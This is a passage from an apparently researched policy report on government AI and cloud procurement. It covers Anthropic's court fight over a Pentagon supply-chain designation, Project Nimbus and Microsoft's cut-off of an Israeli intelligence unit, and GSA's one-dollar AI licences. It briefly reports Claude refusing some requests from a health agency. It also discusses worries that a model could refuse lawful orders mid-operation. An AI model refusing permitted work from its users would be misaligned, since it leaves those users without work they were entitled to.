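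Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Her ruling addresses that uncertainty mainly as a technical matter of whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude, while Thayer's concern also covers what a contract may forbid.

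### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

The appeals court in Washington had seemed sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

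In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Rao. His reasoning, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), depends on a few words of the 2018 law. The law treats a product as a supply-chain risk if "any person" could "manipulate" its design or operation and so "deny" its function. "Any person" is not limited to enemies, and Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

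Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote switch, and the majority did not dispute this. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training each time it makes a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military would soon fall behind if it stayed on one approved version, but accepting updates would mean accepting whatever the developer had trained into them.

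This is the government's best argument, though it applies to any dependence on a commercial model. The department's testing would probably catch a new Claude that refused a whole category of orders, but it might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, perhaps in the middle of a battle. OpenAI has full discretion over the classifiers that screen the military's requests, so it could deny the department a function more easily than Anthropic could. On the majority's reading, the law seems to cover OpenAI as well, and the secretary decides whether to apply it.

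The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Letting the department's contracts with Anthropic lapse would not have removed Claude from the other companies' products in which it was embedded.

Hegseth had cited urgency to skip the advance notice that the law normally requires. The majority held that any procedural error was harmless because the department sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider.

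The two courts disagree most plainly about speech. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Much of the evidence, including Michael's memorandum, appeared in both cases. The two possible motives are hard to separate because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the refusal and the public criticism. Lin's reading better explains the memorandum's complaints about the press, while the majority's is a more plausible account of the 24 February ultimatum, which Hegseth tied to the contract term.

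Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. One designation can therefore be invalid while the other remains in force, which is enough to keep Claude out of the department's own systems.

### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive interference. On her reading, a supplier that openly states its restrictions and keeps to them does not interfere in this way. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to meet the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat itself. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*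 says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which appears to be a slip, since she argued the opposite.

Kevin Frazier made a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The literal text supports the majority, because Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Henderson's reading gives more effect to the neighbouring words and avoids turning a law about tampering into a general power over suppliers who set conditions.

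On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the company's four arguments. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that treating the missing notice as harmless defeats the purpose of requiring it. It also argues that an American company now gets less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which are normally entitled to advance notice, and that the majority overlooked the department's own words about Anthropic's ideology.

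The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The losing side can still ask the Supreme Court to step in.

### Who should set the limits

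The main argument for leaving decisions about war to officials is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a department's budget, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not sell the military a vital tool and keep control over lawful uses of it. The acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, also insisted that operational control belongs to the military, according to MeriTalk.

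There are also practical reasons not to let suppliers set such limits. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to phone the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. No commander under missile attack could work like that. The department also buys from thousands of suppliers, and if each could attach moral conditions, officers would need a lawyer to tell them which tools they could use on which mission. People who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike another company's. A supplier with different politics might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, and it would have the same right to do so. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it for everyone.

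Two incidents made officials doubt that Anthropic would not interfere in operations. After the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in it. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the government's disease control agency. Neither incident is strong evidence, since Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the raid, and the health agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic worked to adapt for it. Still, a military planner could reasonably worry about what the company would do next time. Lawfare acknowledged that Claude raised real questions about supplier reliability but concluded that the designation went beyond the statute.

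Anthropic's defenders argue that a promise to use a model lawfully restrains an agency only where there is a law to obey. The department can waive or rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, and agencies can buy Americans' personal data from brokers. In those areas, "all lawful uses" means roughly whatever the department decides, and Anthropic's contract was the one limit that officials could not lift by themselves. Defenders also argue that the developer knows how its model fails and can set limits on its use without trying to run the department's operations, just as a crane maker can certify a crane for ten tonnes without trying to run the building site.

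On this view, "veto" is the wrong word because the restrictions were terms that the department's platform partners had accepted, and Anthropic could not enforce them remotely or even tell whether anyone had broken them. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond those terms. Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only the right not to supply its product for two purposes, and offered to help the department move off its product.

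The more serious criticism is that punishing Anthropic encourages other developers to drop their own safeguards. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen briefs supported Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. One of them, the computer industry group CCIA, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeal ruling had left contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

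It is hard to measure how far the penalty changed developers' behaviour. By May eight companies had accepted "lawful operational use", but Google had abandoned its pledge on weapons a year before the dispute and OpenAI signed on the day of the designation, so both might have agreed without the penalty. The penalty matters more for the next negotiation, because any developer that wants to keep a limit now knows it may be penalised for refusing to drop it.

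Much of the argument for official control supports the department's right to buy elsewhere, which Anthropic never disputed. It does not justify a ban on the company's unrelated business with military contractors, or an order to agencies with no role in war. But Anthropic's contract was weak protection for the public. It bound only users of one company's model, relied on the department's honesty, and lasted until the department found another supplier. A statute on autonomous weapons or bulk data would bind the military whichever model it used, and would address the objection that a private company had written the rule.

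### Who depended on whom

The department could not stop using Claude immediately. Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the change, and Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. The government was relying on a supplier it had just called a danger to national security, while the country was at war with Iran. The 180 days ended at the start of September. That month DefenseScoop's Vincent reported that the department was poised to move its last classified work off Claude by October.

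The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic was short by the standards of government software. The NHS has found it much harder to plan for replacing Palantir. Anthropic's position was weaker because its model was used largely inside Palantir's Maven, which could switch to another model. A developer that enters through a partner's platform gains access faster, but the partner controls the relationship with the users.

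Anthropic quickly lost access, though the department still needed Claude. Some civilian agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's post, and the nuclear weapons agency in the Department of Energy issued stop-work orders within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved a project for the drug regulator to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction in March prevented much of that loss, so the estimate was never tested.

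The break was less complete than the announcements suggested. On 7 April Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, after briefing senior officials on it. Ten days later Amodei was discussing possible collaboration with the White House. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, started using Mythos around the same time, while the department's order to remove Anthropic's products was still in force.

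## Google, Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers to Israel's military

Anthropic had its two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude in writing, though it could not see whether the Pentagon followed them. Google and Amazon seem to have given up more in 2021, when they agreed to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli state, including its armed forces. According to leaked contract documents, they may not cut Israel off even if it breaks their usage policies. Microsoft bid for the same work and lost, but sold to Israel's military separately under its ordinary terms. In 2025 it withdrew some services from an intelligence unit after journalists revealed what the unit was storing.

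### What Project Nimbus covers

Project Nimbus, which Israel's Finance Ministry began in 2019, is the plan to move the government onto cloud services, which rent out storage and processing power in a provider's data centres. In April 2021 the ministry chose Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) for work worth $1.2 billion, as Orbach (2021) reported in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*. Oracle and Microsoft, which lost along with IBM, had gone to court that week to try to delay the announcement.

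The government gained data centres in Israel that are subject to Israeli law. Google and Amazon also promised purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20 percent of the contract, according to Calcalist's *AWS and Google set to generate 3,000 new jobs*. The ministry's accountant general hinted at a price about 20 percent below global list prices, though outsiders cannot check what other governments paid.

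Google expected to earn much more than its share of the Project Nimbus contract. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report in which Google's staff estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, because banks and companies such as the drug maker Teva would use it too. The contract's first term is seven years, but Google's staff noted that Israel could extend the contract to as many as 23.

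As part of the deal, Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would train with Israel's security agencies, join their drills and receive information that they could not share with the company. Google's cloud business had no such arrangement with any other country at the time.

### Google's description and the military's use

Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus serves ordinary ministries and is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. But the *Nimbus Tender* page of Israel's Government Procurement Administration lists the Defence Ministry and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the project's partners. Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* reports that Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's computing centre, told a conference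 in July 2024 that the army was using commercial cloud services, which she credited with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

Google's staff had expected unclassified work from the Defence Ministry and from Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. Classified work was to go through a second contract, code-named Natrolite, and Google has not said whether it is involved. Google's public description may therefore be accurate about what Nimbus was designed for, but that design does not limit how the government can use it. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) found an overview of the contract on Israel's public procurement portal, according to which the government "may make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogues.

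Israel also requires its state-owned arms makers to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). Amazon has sold cloud services to the weapons companies Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, and declined to tell The Intercept (2025) whether it had assessed the human rights impact of those sales.

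The most specific report about AI came from *The Guardian* in November 2026. Citing leaked documents and military sources, it reported that the IDF had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the war to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The army had collected many such pictures at checkpoints. It reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and the IDF declined to discuss its contracts.

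### What the suppliers agreed to

In October 2025, +972 Magazine, the Hebrew site Local Call and *The Guardian* published an investigation based on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and on sources familiar with the negotiations. The Wire republished it. The public evidence about Nimbus varies in strength.

| Term or use | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
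| Confidential "adjusted" terms replace the companies' standard ones | Tender overview that Israel published | Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus |
| The companies may not suspend or restrict service, even if Israel breaks their policies | Leaked contract documents; a Finance Ministry lawyer also said in 2021 that they could not terminate | Google won't say which demands it accepted |
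| The companies must secretly signal when a foreign court makes them hand over data | Leaked contract documents | Both companies deny evading the law; the ministry calls the claim that it makes them break the law baseless |
| Google expected "very limited visibility" into Israel's use | Leaked internal Google report | Google did not answer detailed questions |
| The IDF used Rekognition on photographs of Palestinians | Leaked documents and unnamed military sources | AWS says it cannot see customers' workloads; the IDF does not comment |
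| Israel planned to move intercepted calls from Microsoft to Amazon | Unnamed intelligence sources | Amazon does not discuss customers without their consent |

Large buyers often negotiate their own terms, so the fact that Israel's were "adjusted" proves little. Their content matters more, but the Finance Ministry refuses to release them. Google's staff understood that customers could use the services for anything legal under the laws that applied to them, which here means Israeli law. That is close to the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the government would apply. Google may therefore be right that Israel signed its acceptable use policy, but the policy would yield to those requirements.

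A Google lawyer warned executives before the bid that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which could also change the terms unilaterally. A human rights consultancy that Google hired recommended withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google had made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the Defence Ministry.

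According to the leaked documents, Israeli officials worried that pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign lawsuits would lead a supplier to stop serving a particular agency. A company that does so reportedly faces legal action and heavy financial penalties under the contract. The ban was not entirely secret. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) notes that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies.

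The leaked contract also requires the companies to signal to Israel when they have handed its data to a foreign country under a gag order. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities compel US cloud companies to hand over data, even data they store abroad, and a court can forbid a company to tell the customer. Under the contract, the company must then pay the Israeli government a sum that identifies the country, using its telephone code followed by enough zeros to make four digits. An American order would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels and an Italian one 3,900. If the company concludes that the gag order rules out even this signal, it must pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000). The company must pay within 24 hours of handing over the data.

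Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that their demands "might collide" with US law and that the companies might have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law. Some legal experts thought the scheme could comply with the letter of a gag order while defeating its purpose. Google called any suggestion of illegality false, and Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Neither company would say whether it had ever made such a payment, and neither expressly denied that the clause exists, though the ministry dismissed the article as misinformation.

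Under these terms, few people can check the arrangement. Shareholders can ask for an audit, but Alphabet's board recommended voting against one in 2025. Employees can protest, but both companies fired some who spoke out against the contracts, according to The Jerusalem Post. Breese reports that Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who objected to Nimbus, helped force Google to reverse course in 2026 on gagging former staff.

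### How journalists found what Microsoft had missed

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Less than three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review and one by an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's Defence Ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. After the report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review.

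Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Defence Ministry. It could do this because the ministry had signed an ordinary commercial contract, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

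Microsoft cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government does in clouds run by other companies, such as Nimbus. Azure data sit in Microsoft's own data centres, but the company promises not to open customers' files in this kind of investigation. Covington's team worked instead from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The team found that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, but could not tell from these records what was in the files. The journalists had sources who knew, and Smith admitted that those sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

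Privacy explains only part of Microsoft's failure to detect the misuse. The company found its September evidence in its own business records, without opening any customer's files, and some of those records presumably existed when the first reviewers interviewed dozens of employees. That first review began with concerns about the targeting of civilians. In August, the journalists gave Microsoft a specific unit and type of data to look for. A shareholder proposal from the social justice group IPJC (2026) emphasized that the newspaper had identified the misuse and the company's own checks had not.

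### What changed in 2026

Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September findings and sets out five changes. The main ones are a stricter review before national security contracts, a closer look at how employees in some countries handle security clearances, and a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. None of the changes lets Microsoft look inside customers' accounts, so the company will still depend on asking better questions beforehand and on employees who speak up. The work on clearances could matter most, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know how a customer uses the system and be legally unable to tell Microsoft. Google's cleared team was meant to work this way.

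The digital rights group EFF and others asked Microsoft in May to publish its findings in full, shortly before reports that the company had fired the head of its Israeli business. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups had already urged it to suspend all business that contributes to serious abuses by the Israeli military. Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI translation to Israel's Defence Ministry and helps protect the country against cyberattacks. In October 2025 The Jerusalem Post wrote that the IDF still relied largely on Microsoft's servers.

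The withdrawal probably did not reduce surveillance. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon, and Microsoft mentioned reports of a transfer to a competing cloud in its summary. If the leaked terms are accurate, Amazon could not have withdrawn its services as Microsoft did. In April 2026, EFF complained that Google and Amazon had taken no meaningful action.

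### Seeing the use and being able to stop it

A supplier can enforce a usage policy only if it can see how the customer uses its product and has the right to act on violations. Microsoft had that right but could not see enough of how Israel's military used its products, so its policy had no effect until a newspaper reported the details. Amazon says it cannot see how customers use its services, and the leaked contract would also remove its right to act. OpenAI claims it can do both on the Pentagon's classified networks, because it runs its own safety stack and says it could terminate the contract for a breach.

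Suppliers can monitor the use of some products more easily than others. A company that stores a file doesn't need to know what it contains, and may be unable to find out if the customer holds the encryption keys. An AI service has to process each request, so the supplier could run automated checks for forbidden uses. A check on Rekognition could plausibly have detected that one military customer was submitting millions of faces, but not whether it was searching for hostages or suspects. The supplier would also need the customer's consent to run such checks, or a contract that doesn't forbid them.

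A government has good reasons to refuse both conditions. Nimbus serves the whole state, and no finance minister would want tax collection or benefits payments to depend on the opinions of a foreign company's employees. The risk of losing service is greatest in wartime, when a government most needs its systems and suppliers face the most pressure to leave. Intelligence agencies cannot let a foreign firm watch their work, and patients would not want Microsoft to read their hospital records to check for misuse. Governments also usually expect a chance to contest a foreign order for their files, which a gag order prevents.

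A supplier's withdrawal can also harm people outside the dispute. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attacks. He asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors are using as evidence.

These arguments justify a guarantee of continuity better than they justify the other reported terms. A contract could require long notice before any cut-off, keep civilian services running whatever happens, and send disputes to arbitration, which Nimbus reportedly already provides for. None of this requires a secret signal that defeats a foreign court's order. The wider argument for leaving such decisions to governments, which also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, relies on voters and legislators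 to restrain officials. It is weaker here because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer who read parts of Google's internal report, told The Intercept that the company knew the risk of abuse but would have little ability to identify or reduce it. Courts have rarely considered whether supplying software in such circumstances makes a company liable.

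Israeli officials may try to depend less on foreign suppliers. The Jerusalem Post called the cut-off of Unit 8200 arbitrary and argued that Israel needs a "sovereign cloud" able to run its own AI models. In November 2026 the head of Israel's AI programme, Erez Askal, warned about relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres. If the army ran openly available models on its own servers, no supplier could monitor its use or cut it off.

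## One-dollar AI licences for US federal agencies

Israel's negotiators wanted cloud suppliers that could not withdraw, while the US government focused on price when buying AI for its civil servants. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) began offering federal agencies a year's use of commercial AI models for a dollar or less. The offers were part of OneGov, GSA's plan to negotiate with each technology company once on behalf of the whole government. When the first terms expired in 2026, GSA had to negotiate again, this time over tools that staff were already using.

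### Five offers and a shared platform

OpenAI made the first offer. Under the deal that GSA (2025) announced on 6 August, an agency could give all its staff ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, with training and 60 days of unlimited access to advanced models. GSA urged other American AI companies to follow, and Anthropic did within a week. Anthropic's offer also covered Congress and the federal courts, if they approved it, and included technical help. Google then asked for 47 cents, xAI for 42 cents and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, for 25 cents.

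The last column below comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list on which the agency now calls AI "super intelligence".

| Product | Opening price per agency | Opening term | Terms on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | $1 | One year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | Up to one year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 | "Through 2026" | $0.47 until February 2027 |
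| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 | 18 months | $0.42 until March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 | Until March 2027 | $0.25 until March 2027 |

FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, gave Claude's price as $1 per user, but GSA (2025) set it at $1 per agency. GSA (2025) described the Google offer as valid through 2026, but *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that it expired on 15 November and that GSA posted an extension two days later. The xAI deal had the longest opening term, according to GSA (2025).

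GSA's own site, USAi, offers models from several companies. Staff get used to that site instead of one developer's product, so an agency can change models without retraining everyone, and it is harder for any developer to gain a deployment foothold. USAi was free, but GSA now charges a platform fee and passes on the cost of usage, so an agency short of money has a reason to buy Gemini directly for 47 cents.

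### What the dollar replaced

ChatGPT Enterprise had previously been on GSA's schedule at $191 per user per year. A GSA spokesperson gave that price in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, and confirmed that the $1 covered every user in an agency, however many there were. For a department with 50,000 staff, a year at the old price would have cost:

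50,000 × $191 = $9,550,000

Under OneGov the department paid $1. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives the company's normal licence fee as $15 per user per month. At that price the same department would pay $9 million a year before usage charges, which is similar to the result from the earlier price.

OpenAI gave up less than $9.55 million in revenue, because few departments would have bought a licence for every employee. Its cost was the computing power that staff used, and it has not published that figure. In return, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may gain practical feedback and political goodwill while Washington debates how to regulate them, according to the business news site PYMNTS. They also gain users who learn their products first. Rivals had to respond quickly, because no developer could easily charge $191 for something a competitor sold for almost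 nothing.

The federal deals may also have given AI developers a way into a larger market. GSA counts about 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools under the deals. OpenAI's 2026 agreement extends to state, local and tribal governments, and the company says about 23 million workers are eligible.

GSA's savings claim warrants the same caution as the $9.55 million figure. The agency attributes about $1.4 billion of savings to the AI deals, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees. That is about twice the old ChatGPT licence price of $191, so GSA presumably counted several products per person or started from higher prices. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT under its agreements. At the old price, a million licences would have cost $191 million. If the $1.4 billion is the list price of everything the agencies received, it greatly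 overstates what they would otherwise have spent.

### When the first terms ended

The $1 price for ChatGPT lasted until 30 September 2026. Since then agencies have paid by use, at half the standard price per token (the small units of text that developers bill by). The agreement announced by GSA (2026) has no platform fee or minimum order and runs for 27 months. Anthropic's $1 offer was originally due to end on 10 August, according to its reseller, Carahsoft, but GSA and Anthropic extended it to the end of October, when a 40 percent discount on usage replaced it.

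Under the new terms, the 50,000-person department no longer has a fixed bill. If its staff each used an average of $32 worth of tokens a month at OpenAI's standard price, the department would pay half of that, or about $9.6 million a year, roughly what the old licences would have cost. It would pay much less if its staff used AI only occasionally, and could pay much more if its programmers ran AI agents all day.

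Consumption pricing therefore replaces one cost problem with another, as Wilkinson (2026) observed in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. The research firm Gartner told customers that such bills are hard to predict because suppliers are not open about how they count tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Growth in use also raises bills. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that federal civilian agencies' use of Claude had risen about 20-fold in a year. Even with the discount, an agency whose use grew that much would now pay about 12 times what its use a year earlier would have cost at full price.

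Agencies had little time to plan for this. GSA announced the new ChatGPT terms 20 days before the old ones ended and the new Claude terms four days before, though officials may have known more in private. A department that had not budgeted for the change had to find the money, ration access, or move staff to another product. Moving is easy for someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, but harder for a team that has connected a model to its case files or written software around it.

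Even so, agencies have not so far had to pay full price after coming to depend on an introductory offer, which is the usual fear about such offers. The most likely reason is competition, since Google was still selling Gemini for 47 cents. GSA also negotiated more protection the second time. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which describes the summary on GSA's website, lists "most-favored pricing", a promise that normally means no comparable customer gets a better price. This does not limit the price itself, because OpenAI could raise its standard rate for everyone and the government's half-price rate would rise with it.

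GSA would have been in a stronger position to negotiate the second year's price if it had done so in 2025, before agencies had adopted the tools. Its announcements of the OpenAI and Anthropic deals did not include a renewal price.

### Claude's removal and return

The government itself can also cut off agencies' access to a tool. GSA dropped Claude from civilian purchasing after President Trump's February order against Anthropic, so civilian staff lost access over a dispute about military use. Having several suppliers let agencies switch to ChatGPT or Gemini at a trivial price, but they still had to redo whatever work they had built on Claude.

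A federal judge later blocked the order. By September GSA was extending the $1 offer again (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), and in October it agreed the new discount. Wilkinson described Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. The health department has since given Anthropic a contract without competition, and FedScoop reported in October that the award was still raising questions. Nothing published so far shows whether the $1 licences helped Anthropic win the contract.

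### Competition, buying-in and gifts

The $1 deals mostly avoided the legal tests that a normal purchase would face. Suppliers added them to existing schedule contracts, so competitors could not protest them to GAO. A $1 order is also far below the sum at which federal buyers must seek competing quotes. A department could therefore adopt one company's product for its entire staff with less paperwork than a routine purchase requires.

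There was still competition, as several of the leading American developers made offers and PYMNTS noted that no agency had to use Claude. Smaller firms that sell access to other companies' models were at a disadvantage because they have to pay for those models and cannot give them away.

Federal purchasing rules have long used the term "buying-in" for selling below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. The rules do not forbid it, but they tell contracting officers to make sure that the supplier does not recover its losses through inflated contract changes or through follow-on contracts for which the buyer analyses the supplier's costs. Buyers seldom analyse costs for commercial software because they compare the price with the market instead. The rule therefore offers little protection against a developer that raises its prices for everyone.

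Gift law does little to restrict one-dollar licences. The *Antideficiency Act* bars officials from accepting voluntary services, partly to stop suppliers from working for nothing and then asking Congress to pay. Agencies also generally need legal authority to accept gifts. But GAO has accepted no-cost contracts when the supplier agrees in advance to claim nothing more, and a binding contract for $1 is even easier to defend because the agency has bought something. Ethics rules on gifts to individual officials do not apply either, since the licence belongs to the agency. These laws were written to protect Congress's control over spending, not to stop suppliers from using low prices to gain influence or future sales. That is the more serious concern about the OneGov deals, as it was about Palantir's £1 contract with the NHS.

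### GSA's AI contract clause

OpenAI says it does not train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers type or receive. On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft contract clause to bind every supplier to similar promises. It gave industry two weeks to comment and planned to put the clause into all new and existing schedule contracts, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

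Beyond its data provisions, the draft would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It would also have stopped a system from refusing a request because of its supplier's policies. The draft appeared a week after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and it would have extended to civilian agencies the kind of terms that Anthropic had just refused.

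GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), published on 17 June, contained a second draft of the clause. The law firm Wiley compared the two drafts in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The second draft limited the licence to the purpose of the contract and replaced a requirement to use only American models with a duty to favour them. The clause now applied only where a language model processes government data, with an exception for AI features inside common products such as word processors. It still overrode any supplier policy that conflicted with it, but suppliers' usage policies could apply to matters it did not cover.

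Under the second draft, the government would own what its staff put into a model and what the model produced. Suppliers could not use either to train models or for other commercial purposes, and would have to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to the contracting newsletter PubKGroup. These terms are similar to the limits on Palantir's use of NHS data and leave a similar gap, because the definition of government data does not clearly cover what a developer learns from seeing how federal staff use its model.

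Contractors at a public meeting in July thought the draft had improved but needed more changes, as Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported. By the August deadline GSA had received more than 75 comments. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, described the main complaints:

- Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. It argued that a company whose platform runs other firms' models cannot answer for how those models behave, and that GSA has no authority to make a rule for the whole government.
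- Nvidia feared that the clause would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their publishers may have no contract with the government and never receive its data, so they could not accept the required duties.
- The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, objected that contractors cannot guarantee a model's political neutrality or stop its developer's staff from reviewing content. The clause includes "unbiased AI principles", which reflect a 2025 order by Trump against ideological bias in the models that the government buys.

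Palantir's and Nvidia's complaints are partly reasonable, because a duty does little good if the company that bears it cannot carry it out. But somebody in the supply chain has to be responsible for government data. If the platform company and the model's developer could each claim the other was responsible, the ban on training would be hard to enforce.

All the comments that Will described came from industry. Civil liberties groups had backed Anthropic in court against similar wording on lawful use, and GSA had removed that wording by June. Advocacy groups had also objected to Grok, which is still on the price list. According to Fortune (2025), more than 30 of them urged the White House budget office to keep it out of federal systems after it produced antisemitic posts, and several Democratic lawmakers questioned GSA about it.

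GSA issued the clause on 1 October as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from its standard purchasing regulations without first completing formal rulemaking. Will (2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*) reported that officials could use it immediately, while Robles (2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*) gave an effective date of 19 October. The text includes some changes that companies had asked for. Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The formal rulemaking is still to come.

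### What agencies got for the money

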